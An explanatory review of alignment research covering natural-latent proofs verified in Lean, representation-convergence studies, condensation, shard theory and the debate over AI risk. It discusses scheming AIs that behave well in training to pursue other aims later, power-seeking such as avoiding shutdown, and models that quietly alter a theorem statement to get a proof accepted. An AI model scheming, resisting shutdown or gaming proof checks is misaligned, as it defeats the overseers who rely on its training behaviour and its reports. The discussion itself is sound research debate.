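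1. Replace the real temperature with a new one, drawn at random from the temperatures that are likely given the state of the mirror. The new latent depends on the mirror alone, so it satisfies one of the redundancy conditions exactly. The authors relied on an earlier result of theirs, according to which this resampling increases the other errors by at most a fixed multiple.
2. Improve the new latent until it is Pareto-optimal, which means that no change can reduce one of its three errors without increasing another.
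3. Use calculus to prove that if two values of such a latent can both occur with the same state of the mirror, they imply the same probabilities for the mirror. Merging the two values then makes none of the errors worse.
4. Merge all such values. Each state of the mirror now goes with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of the mirror.

Here, two values would probably remain: "warm enough to fog the mirror" and "not warm enough". Another reader noticed that the example works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

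Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to underlie nearly all their later work on natural latents. Their announcement also described a practical use. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a dataset, by searching for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Given the theorem, a researcher who found such a triple would know to compute the deterministic quantity that connects the variables. One reader, who had begun to worry that the programme was stuck, was delighted.

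Two weeks later, Wentworth and Lorell cited the proof as their reason for using only deterministic latents in a new paper, though that paper's theorem about translation between agents did not depend on the proof.

### The mistake

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty in a project with Dovetail, an alignment research group. The announcement came just before they started, so they decided to work through the proof and look for a better constant. Harwood and Gillen recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they took about 20 hours to find a fatal flaw, and several more days to understand it and be sure.

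The flaw was in the earlier result about resampling. The errors of a natural latent are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly one distribution Q predicts outcomes that really follow another distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q)

This quantity is awkward to work with, but when P and Q are close, it is approximately 2 · Σ(√P − √Q)², which behaves like an ordinary squared distance. The proof had to deal with distributions that aren't close, so it scaled down most of the probabilities in P and Q together until the differences between them were tiny, and then used the approximation.

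But the approximation is accurate only when the ratio between an outcome's probabilities under P and Q is close to 1. Suppose an outcome has probability z under P and 4z under Q. As z shrinks, the difference between the square roots of these probabilities shrinks towards zero, but Q still makes the outcome four times as likely as P does. For small z, the true divergence is about 1.61z and the approximation gives 2z, which is 24 per cent too high however small z becomes. If Q instead makes the outcome far less likely than P does, the approximation can be too low by any factor.

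Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the neglected terms are multiplied by probabilities that go to zero, so the mistake might be harmless. After studying the mathematics and the code, they agreed that it was not harmless, because everything in the calculation goes to zero at the same rate and the neglected terms never become small relative to the rest.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than ten. With Lorell's help, they turned it into a family of distributions in which the factor grows without limit, so a larger constant could not fix this step.

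In the worst cases, nearly all the probability is on one outcome, and other outcomes have probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. So had Gillen, who spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before he began to doubt the proof. The pair then recalculated everything with sympy, a program that can work to any precision, but switched to Mathematica after discovering that a bug in sympy sometimes made it lose precision without warning.

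The warning signs were therefore visible to both teams, and both had a sensible reason to ignore them. Two people who wanted to learn the technique found the mistake by reading the proof slowly. Few people read a proof of this kind line by line unless they plan to build on it. The comments under the announcement are mostly congratulations and good questions about the new steps, and the reader with the bathroom example said they had read only the recap.

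### Trying to rescue it

Wentworth and Lorell thanked the pair and posted a running log of their attempts at a repair. Early on, they thought there was a more than 80 per cent chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They considered abandoning Kullback–Leibler divergence as their measure of error. After an evening of exchanges with a language model, they also proved a weaker substitute for the resampling result: if one forces a latent to depend only on X₁, and then forces the result to depend only on X₂, the final error is at most the sum of the errors from doing each separately. They hoped to rebuild the theorem on this but didn't manage to. They added corrections at the top of the original posts and gave up the $500 they had jokingly awarded themselves.

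The counterexample had refuted one step of the proof, but the conjecture still looked true. Gillen searched for pairs of observables that would violate it, but in every pair tried, the deterministic error was at most twice the stochastic error.

He and Harwood then tried to prove the conjecture themselves, starting with two latents that are available for any pair of observables X and Y:

- A constant latent explains nothing. Its redundancy errors are zero, and its mediation error is everything the observables share, I(X;Y).
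- A copy of X has no mediation error, and X determines it completely. Its only error is the uncertainty that remains for someone who sees only Y, which is H(X|Y). For a copy of Y, it is H(Y|X).

There is therefore always a deterministic latent whose total error is at most

min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ]

Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. A latent that copies Y has an error of h(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q) bits, and a constant latent has an error of 1 − h(q) bits. The copy is better when q is 0.01, with an error of 0.08 bits, and the constant is better when q is 0.3, with an error of 0.12 bits. The smaller of the two errors is largest near q = 0.11, where both are half a bit and no other deterministic latent does better.

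A noisy latent can beat them both. When X and Y agree, let the latent equal their shared value 95 per cent of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, let it be a fresh coin flip. Harwood and Gillen's numerical search found that the best stochastic latents have this form. For q = 0.11, the errors in bits are:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
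| Constant | 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy of Y | 0 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.50 |
| Noisy latent (stochastic errors) | 0.07 | 0.1025 and 0.1025 | 0.275 |

The best deterministic total is about 1.82 times the stochastic one, the worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found for variables with two possible values. Long computer searches over variables with three values found about 1.79, apart from a few higher figures that appeared when the search got stuck.

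The ratio is worse for each latent's largest error than for its total error. The copy's 0.50 is almost five times 0.1025, and a reader of the bounty post had found a very similar case. A latent that records whether X and Y are both 1 reduces the factor to about two and a half, because its error is split evenly between the two redundancy conditions.

To complete a proof this way, the pair needed to show that no stochastic latent can have an error much smaller than the minimum above. A reader pointed out that this is false in general. In the counterexample, two strings of 2k random bits have identical first halves and unrelated second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, with no error of either kind. The strings share k bits, and each leaves k bits of the other unknown, so constants and copies both have errors of k bits. A proof for larger variables therefore has to find the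 shared part instead of choosing between a constant and a copy.

Another attempt treated a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. By standard inequalities, the redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average error of its parts, but the proof needed a lower bound. The pair came closest with two-valued variables whose values are equally likely, though even there they had not ruled out a better stochastic latent of a completely different form. In January 2026, they wrote that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two.

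### Lorell's proof

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He had spent about a month trying different ways to have language models translate the problem into Lean and prove it.

The theorem says that there is a fixed number C with the following property. For any two observables X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of X and Y such that, for every latent Λ,

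I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ]

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket on the right is the total stochastic error of Λ. The same C works for every distribution and for observables of any size.

In this first version, C was 1771. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, this guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 3 × 1771 = 5,313 times ε, whereas the bounty's target was two or three times ε. Lorell didn't try to explain where the 1771 came from. He also declined to write the proof out in prose, and said he had not gone through its internals very carefully.

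Another researcher had spent about two weeks on the same task with Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic. Fable produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, but it had found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and after another week it still hadn't produced a complete Lean version. The researcher gave up without knowing how much of the argument was correct. If Lorell's proof had been written in ordinary prose, its correctness might also have remained unknown, since few people would have read hundreds of steps of machine-written mathematics without some assurance that they were right.

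### Checking the statement

Lean checks every step of a proof with a small program called the kernel. If the kernel accepts the proof, the remaining risk is mostly that the proved statement differs from the intended theorem. A model that can't prove the intended theorem may add an assumption or change a definition, and then correctly prove something else.

One reader asked two AI models to look for tricks of this kind, and they found none. Better evidence came from a commenter who had written a Lean version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. With a little extra code to connect the two versions, Lorell's proof also proved the commenter's statement. The commenter then ran the proof through comparator, a tool designed to catch cheating in proofs, and so did not need to rely on anything an AI had said. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems also uses comparator, and accepts any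 correct proof that passes its tests without judging whether people can read it.

A follow-up shows that the risk exists even when nobody is cheating. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number. He read the formal statement and was happy with it. He later noticed that the proof covered only "weak" natural latents, which one can recover after dropping any one observable. He had meant "strong" ones, which one can recover from any single observable. Lean had accepted the proof because it was valid for the weaker statement. He has since added the strong version and the cases in between.

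### From 1771 to less than 7

Once the proof was public, people competed to lower the constant. The same contributor used Fable to reduce it to 698, and later versions reached 517 and then 96. Alexis Olson, another contributor, then combined several people's work into a single Lean proof that C is less than 7. The people who offered the bounty had once hoped for 9, but that was a limit on individual errors, while Olson's is a limit on totals.

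Others looked for distributions that require a large constant. Lorell's tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, close to the 1.82 that Gillen and Harwood found. Contributors raised the lower bound to 1.94, 1.95 and 1.96, and one wondered whether the answer was exactly 2. An explicit distribution built on 30 points around a circle rules that out, because it requires a constant slightly above 2. This result rests on computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds, not on Lean. If it is right, the smallest possible C lies between 2 and 7.

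Olson has published a proof that a factor of 2 is enough for two-valued variables. So variables with more values behave somewhat worse. Gillen and Harwood had worried about this, but they found no sign of it in their searches over three-valued variables.

The contributor who reached 698 disliked adding the three errors together. He wanted a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the stochastic latent's, with a limit on redundancy alone. Another reader posted a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5 that is simple enough to check by hand. It uses the coin flip and its noisy copy again, with q = 0.11. The latent reveals X with probability 1 per cent and is otherwise blank.

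The mediation error is then 99 per cent of 0.50, or 0.495 bits, and the redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, just over the limit. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors totalling at least 0.50 bits, a hundred times as much. Making the latent blank more often can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The counterexample depends on the limit being strict, since even a little slack would allow the constant latent. The contributor agreed that this version was false and began work on a weaker one.

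### A proof without an explanation

The 2025 proof was readable and seemed to explain why the theorem should be true, but it was wrong. The correct proof from 2026 offered no such explanation. One reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had no common-sense proof, and whether some intermediate theory was missing or the conjecture was slightly unnatural. Lorell had no idea, but hoped to learn the answer from a simpler proof.

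This is why people went on reducing the constant after the question was settled. Lorell thought that if the true value is near 2, a proof that gives 500 probably uses methods that have little to do with the problem's real structure. He also wanted a constructive proof, which would tell a researcher how to find Γ. The researcher who had given up on Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant. Olson's proof comes with a blueprint (a readable outline linked to the Lean code), and the proof for two-valued variables also exists in prose. As of early October 2026, nobody in the discussion had offered a simple explanation of the general case.

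### How much the theorem mattered

Whether the theorem is useful in a given case depends on the size of the constant C. Two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin of unknown bias share about 3.9 bits of information, and the bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most C bits. A constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits, so the guarantee adds nothing here even if C = 7. With that C, the guarantee starts to help when the batches share more than 7 bits, which takes about 75,000 flips each. With C = 1771, each batch would need more than 2^3,500 flips. Rounding the bias sensibly may do much better than the guarantee in this example, but the theorem is meant for cases where nobody knows what to round.

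The deterministic definition is now known to cover every case the stochastic one does, up to a constant factor. Wentworth and Lorell had assumed this in September 2025, and for most of the following year they had only numerical evidence for it. Their translation theorem was never in doubt. The contributor who extended the result to many observables wrote that he had enjoyed the challenge and used a great many tokens on it, but didn't think the problem was particularly important to the natural abstractions agenda compared with many others. That seems right, because the strongest objections to the programme concern which minds use natural latents and how anyone could find one inside a network, and a better constant doesn't affect either objection.

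## Tests and rival theories of shared concepts, 2024–2026

In 2022, Wentworth predicted that neural networks and people would share most of their concepts. The largest tests came from machine-learning researchers outside his programme who were investigating a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared how different networks arrange the same pictures and sentences. The networks seem to share broad categories, but re-tests in 2026 weakened the evidence that they share anything finer.

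### Pictures and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, the shadows are data, such as a photograph and a caption of the same event.

One can picture a network's activations for an input as a point in space. Two networks use different axes, so comparing the positions directly is meaningless. Huh and colleagues instead compared which points lie close together:

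1. Collect n images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. Give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model.
3. For each image, find its k nearest neighbours in the vision model. For its caption, find the k nearest neighbours in the language model.
4. Count the image-caption pairs that appear in both lists, divide by k, and average over all n pairs.

In symbols,

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

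With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, unrelated models score about 0.01 and identical arrangements score 1.

Language models that predicted text better also matched the vision models better, but the image-text scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did.

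They gave three reasons to expect convergence. Few arrangements work well for many tasks at once, large networks are more likely than small ones to find the best arrangement, and training favours simple solutions. They also worked out an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Training pushes it towards an arrangement f with

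f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant

The fraction is large when a tends to occur near b. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, the images occur together just as often as the matching sentences do, so a vision model and a language model learn the same arrangement. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and a belief in free speech is hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this limit and found that more detailed captions made the two kinds of model's arrangements more similar.

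### Correcting for chance

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two distortions. Larger networks usually have more activations per input, which raises many similarity scores even for unrelated networks. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper network is therefore more likely to score high by chance.

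To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and then repeated the whole search for the best match. After many shuffles, they knew the score τ that mismatched data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

max[ 0, (observed − τ) / (1 − τ) ]

An observed score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 (invented numbers) becomes 0.20.

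They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a common measure of overall geometry, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For another geometric measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore share more nearest neighbours with vision models, though the distances to those neighbours don't match. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

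In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while linear CKA is global and depends on them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 points into a single tree, using the 1,023 links with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two networks had in common. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the results closely matched the ranking by nearest neighbours (a correlation of 0.968).

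They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on its rescaled lengths d₁ and d₂ in the two networks:

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

Here τ sets how much mismatch the test tolerates. A 10 per cent difference in length gives a weight of 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. The average score for the tree fell to 35 per cent of its original value when τ was 0.1 and to 5.5 per cent when τ was 0.01. A fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The advantage of larger models also faded as the test became stricter, which is more informative.

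The tree captures less global structure than it seems to, because it always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. The two measures therefore agree, unsurprisingly. The paper by You and colleagues makes a good case that distances converge much less than neighbours do, but a weaker case that networks share a global structure.

### A collection of 15 million

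Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the nearest-neighbour score itself. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle, because nothing is closer. Among millions, the nearest picture may show a car in the same pose while the nearest caption describes the same model in a different pose, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

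To test this, the researchers kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger collections. The ten-neighbour score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million pairs. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

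The score did stay stable when k grew with the collection, remaining at 1 per cent of its size. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1 per cent, so it measured agreement on broad categories, as did the re-test by Gröger and colleagues. The tree built by You and colleagues used the same 1,024 pairs, so it can't show whether finer agreement exists either.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the match had kept improving with newer language models. They tested 55 models, including recent ones stronger than any in the 2024 study. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the old trend predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense. They compared the language models with only one family of vision models,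 which may have limited the match.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether the captions left out too much by using more detailed ones, up to 500 words per picture. Agreement improved, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. The weaker patterns weren't noise, because each model used them consistently, but vision and language models organise the details differently.

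This is strong evidence against the idea that any sufficiently good network will reach the same detailed concepts whatever it learns from. But that idea is stronger than Wentworth's theorem on natural latents, which applies to two minds that make the same predictions about the same observables. A model trained only on captions never observed the pose of the car.

### Shared world or shared data?

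The remaining agreement also has a mundane explanation, which is that people chose what the training data would show. Vision models learn from photographs of things people thought worth photographing, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. Both would learn the concept of a car even if cars were an arbitrary way to divide up the world, because people already divide it up that way. Adding satellite images and medical scans only partly removes this influence, since people also decide what those instruments record. A network that learned only from simulated quantum systems might form concepts that match none of ours.

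Critics who make this argument also question Wentworth's favourite example, the box of gas. They correctly point out that the entropy of a gas depends on how finely one groups its microscopic states, and that physics doesn't determine the grouping. But Wentworth summarises the gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules, which don't depend on how the states are grouped.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical version of the objection, arguing that convergence between networks doesn't establish a single underlying reality for them to converge on. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

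The best empirical reply comes from networks that learn about atoms, because photographs and everyday categories can't explain why these networks represent matter in similar ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of characters, while others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms. The two kinds still arranged small molecules in similar ways, with higher similarity scores than anyone had found between vision and language models. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones were also more similar to the best one.

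Shared training data could explain some of the similarity between models. For familiar materials, two models with different designs but the same training data were more alike than two with the same design but different data. Human choices about which compounds to include and how to simulate them could also contribute. One model predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented the molecules quite differently from the other accurate models, so accuracy doesn't guarantee similar representations.

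When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models of materials on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the models predicted badly, and their representations collapsed into a similar form that left out important chemical information. This complicates the case for shared concepts, because a high similarity score can mean that two networks are missing the same information.

Why an AI shares human concepts may not matter much for alignment, since developers could still find those concepts if it learned them from human writing. But the match would then depend on current training methods, and it could weaken if later systems learn mainly from other sources. Wentworth's hypothesis, if true, would offer more assurance that the match will last.

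### From similarity to a usable concept

Even with near-perfect similarity scores, developers would lack most of what they need for Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's search. They would have to know exactly where the AI represents the target concept. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't show this, because rotating all of a network's points together changes its activations without changing the distances between points. Two networks can therefore score a perfect 1 while using completely different activations to represent the same concept.

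The scores are also averages over many inputs, mostly ordinary pictures and captions. Two networks could agree about almost everything in Wikipedia and still differ on what counts as consent. Such a small difference matters a great deal once a powerful search process optimizes for the concept, because the search may find unusual cases where the AI's version differs from the human one. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed least on fine distinctions.

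The concept would also have to stay the same as the AI becomes more capable. These studies compare finished models of different sizes rather than following one concept through the training of a single system, and a trend towards greater similarity doesn't guarantee that any particular concept won't change. The collapse that Edamadaka and colleagues found is a reason for concern, since a more capable system will meet situations that its training data didn't cover.

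### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's rival theory, condensation, describes a whole system of latents instead of a single one. According to Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, the theory starts from Claude Shannon's problem of how to encode information compactly. Shannon's solution assumes that one has to encode everything. In Eisenstat's version, a typical question concerns only part of the information, so it helps to keep related pieces together and unrelated ones apart. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski compares this to sorting the information into droplets, whereas compression mashes it all together.

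Each droplet, or store, has a label that lists the observables it helps to describe. To answer a question about some observables, one must read every store whose label includes any of them. In the four-by-four table used earlier to explain natural latents, for example, X1 and X2 contain 2 bits each and share 1 bit, which identifies the block (low for values 1 and 2, high for 3 and 4).

| Way of storing the information | Bits read for X1 | Bits read for X2 | Bits read for both |
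|---|---|---|---|
| One store for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One store for X1 and another for X2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared store for the block, plus one for the remaining detail of each | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The last row can't be improved, because X1 and X2 each contain 2 bits and the pair contains 3. In that row, the shared store holds the block, which is also the natural latent. With two observables, sorting the information without waste requires the shared store to be an exact natural latent.

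The theories give different results with three observables. For example, a photograph of a ginger cat, a written description of it and a recording of its miaow all reveal that the animal is a cat, but only the photograph and the description reveal its colour. "Cat" fails the mediation condition because the photograph and the description are still connected through the colour, and "ginger cat" fails the redundancy condition because the recording doesn't reveal the colour. No other variable satisfies both conditions across all three observables. Condensation can represent both facts by putting the species in a store labelled with all three observables and the colour in one labelled with the photograph and the description.

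Eisenstat's main result is an agreement theorem. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions and have each sorted their information with almost no waste. Then each of Alice's latents is almost determined by Bob's latent for the same group of observables, together with his latents for any larger groups that include it. She may need those extra latents. In the table, suppose Alice's latent for X1 alone records whether the value is odd or even, while Bob's records whether it is outer (1 or 4) or inner (2 or 3). "Outer" alone doesn't determine whether the value is odd, but "outer" and the block together do, because the outer value is 1 in the low block and 4 in the high block.

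This guarantee is weaker than the one for a natural latent, but condensation provides the kind of many-latent structure that Wentworth and Lorell expected everyday concepts to need. Condensation doesn't help with two flips of a coin of unknown bias, which have no good natural latent and so can't be sorted without waste either. The agreement theorem also doesn't show that training leads a network to sort its knowledge this way.

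### Natural latents in trained networks

The experiments on pictures, captions and atoms measured which inputs lie close together. They did not check for mediation or redundancy, so they were not tests for natural latents. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists eight outputs of the research programme, including Eisenstat's theory and the paper by Huh and colleagues, but no title mentions a search for natural latents in a trained network. Such a list could easily miss a small or unpublished attempt. Wentworth ran his simple checks on digit-recognising networks before he and Lorell had defined natural latents.

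A direct test could start with photographs cut in half. Researchers would look in a network's activations for a latent that they can recover from either half alone (redundancy) and that accounts for everything the two halves have in common (mediation), then look for its equivalent in a second network. A broad category such as "kitchen" might come close, since either half is usually enough to identify it. Redundancy would be fairly easy to check, because it only requires predicting the same quantity from each half. Mediation is much harder to check, because the latent also has to account for shared lighting, colours, camera angle and any object that crosses the cut.

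## What became of shard theory and its authors, 2023–2026

Turner worked on shard theory from February to December 2022, then largely stopped writing theory. When Richard Ngo complained that the theory's supporters were neglecting its most interesting question, Turner replied that he had more to write, but had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew these ideas, or that they themselves had invented them long ago, and he thought those readers hadn't understood the ideas. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. More theory seemed less important to him while he hadn't confirmed by experiment that real networks develop several situational shards at all.

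In October 2024, Turner added that AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, wait for them to ask how, and then credit shard theory. Turner started working on the maze network and steering vectors soon afterwards. People asked about steering, but it works without shard theory, so its success gave them little reason to adopt the theory.

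Steering raised Gemini's truthfulness scores, but on a newer version of the model it did no better than good prompts. Turner counted this as slight evidence against shard theory, because he had expected a steering vector to strengthen a "truthful mode" that many situations activate only weakly. The result doesn't damage the theory much, since a good prompt might activate the same mode.

### Misleading names

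Much of Turner's later writing criticises how other alignment researchers argue. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, he argued that the field's terms imply conclusions nobody has established. He took an example from an older critique of AI programs, in which a programmer who names a program's main loop "understand" has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. If the loop is named "G0034" instead, the programmer has to convince people by showing what it does. Turner's list of suspect terms includes "reward", "optimal", "hallucination" and "power-seeking", the last of which he had used in the titles of his own papers.

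One commenter agreed that such words mislead people who never look at the training process behind them, but said that most of the relevant researchers already accepted this. The commenter also thought the terms do little harm to people who have used them long enough in technical work. Another reader suggested adding "shard" to the list.

### The power-seeking theorems

Before shard theory, Turner had spent years proving theorems about instrumental convergence, the idea that certain steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. He defined the power of a state s as

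POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V*(s) is the largest total reward an agent can collect starting from s, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, and E is the average over reward functions.

Suppose an agent can either be switched off permanently or enter a corridor leading to three rooms, where it must pick one and stay there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random number. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the largest of three. An agent that maximises its average reward in the long run will choose the corridor for three-quarters of all reward functions, because each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward and the corridor leads to three of them.

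The original theorems assume an agent that acts optimally for its reward function, and by mid-2022 Turner no longer believed that training produces such agents. In October 2024, he wrote that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal without stating this assumption. He was proud of the mathematics, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the best-known paper so that it would stop misleading people about trained systems.

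Turner hasn't given up the subject, though. A follow-up paper from 2022 replaced optimal agents with a much broader class of decision-makers, and he relies on it in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. That essay answers Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who argued that if you picked a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some enormous technological feat, with shorter plans more likely, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. Bensinger concluded that the danger lies in the task and not in the AI's character.

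Turner replied that nobody can say what "most plans" do without assuming how an AI picks plans. To use invented numbers, suppose the best plan overall has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan has 80 per cent. The ten-point gap, which Turner calls the alignment tax, is a fact about the world. Whether an AI accepts the lower chance depends on how it makes decisions, which Turner calls its psychology.

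A commenter thought this was true but not much of an answer. Closing an opening between two containers of gas will not trap nearly all the molecules on one side, because very few arrangements of the molecules would put them there, even though a fast enough device could in principle sort them. In the same way, "most successful plans are deadly" could be a good first explanation of what real AIs would do, even if a safer way of choosing plans is possible. Turner disagreed in part, but his essay already allowed for a weaker claim, that optimising hard for success tends to produce systems that choose dangerous plans. He had found a missing premise in Bensinger's argument, but that premise may still be true.

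### Pope's optimism

Quintin Pope continued to argue publicly about AI risk. When AXRP interviewed him in June 2023 as one of shard theory's leading researchers, he was a PhD student at Oregon State University, applying language-processing techniques to biological data. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he responded to Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Part of Pope's answer was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." One reader objected that this assumes the AI's developers are trying to align it.

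Pope also rejected the comparison between training an AI and evolution, which Yudkowsky and others use to argue that an AI won't adopt the goal it is trained for. Turner takes a similar view and thinks AI training is better compared to the way a person's reward circuitry shapes the values they learn. Shard theory starts from this comparison, which doesn't lead to the same pessimistic conclusion. But Turner would rather researchers dropped the analogies and ran experiments on language models.

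In late 2023, Pope and Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, launched a website called AI Optimists with the essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. One of their main arguments was that AIs are "white boxes", because developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also argued that training would tend to remove an AI's secret plans, since it adjusts the circuits that would carry them out.

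Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, was much more pessimistic. He pointed out that a person can keep a desire secret for years without acting on it, and without the brain's continued learning erasing it. Belrose found the objection confusing. She denied that her and Pope's case depended on future AI resembling a language model, and thought it held for any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly.

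Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside the network. He agreed that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined that hope.

The most telling reply about the 1 per cent figure came from a commenter under Byrnes's essay. The commenter saw reasonable hope that aligned systems could help align slightly smarter ones, and so on upwards, but couldn't see how the chance of failure could be below 1 per cent when Pope and Belrose had offered no concrete proposal for doing this. Much of Pope and Belrose's evidence was about systems that people can still supervise, but most of the estimated risk comes from systems beyond human supervision.

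### Counting schemers

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes one reason to expect "scheming", in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed this reason in a report. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any ultimate goal, since good behaviour in training serves them all, whereas a well-behaved non-schemer must have one of a few acceptable goals. There are therefore many more possible schemers than well-behaved non-schemers, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

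Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network must learn a yes-or-no rule for strings of ten binary digits. There are 1,024 strings, and the training data give the right answer for 900 of them. The remaining 124 answers could each be yes or no, so 2^124 rules fit the data. Only one is right everywhere, and nearly all the others get about half of the unseen strings wrong. The same reasoning implies that the trained network will do no better than chance on new strings, but in practice networks often do far better, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

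Some readers agreed that a strict count of goals is very weak evidence. But one objected to comparing scheming with memorisation, arguing that networks generalise well today partly because researchers worked hard to stop them from memorising their data, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Before that work, the reader argued, people would have been right to worry about memorisation.

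Turner had read a draft of the essay, and it inspired his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). He wrote that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that language models will become schemers through pretraining and light training on human feedback. Without schemers, he argued, researchers could learn much more from experiments on future AIs and could use those AIs as tools. He also called a passage in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book, "nonsense" for describing reinforcement learning as creating systems that seek to maximise reward.

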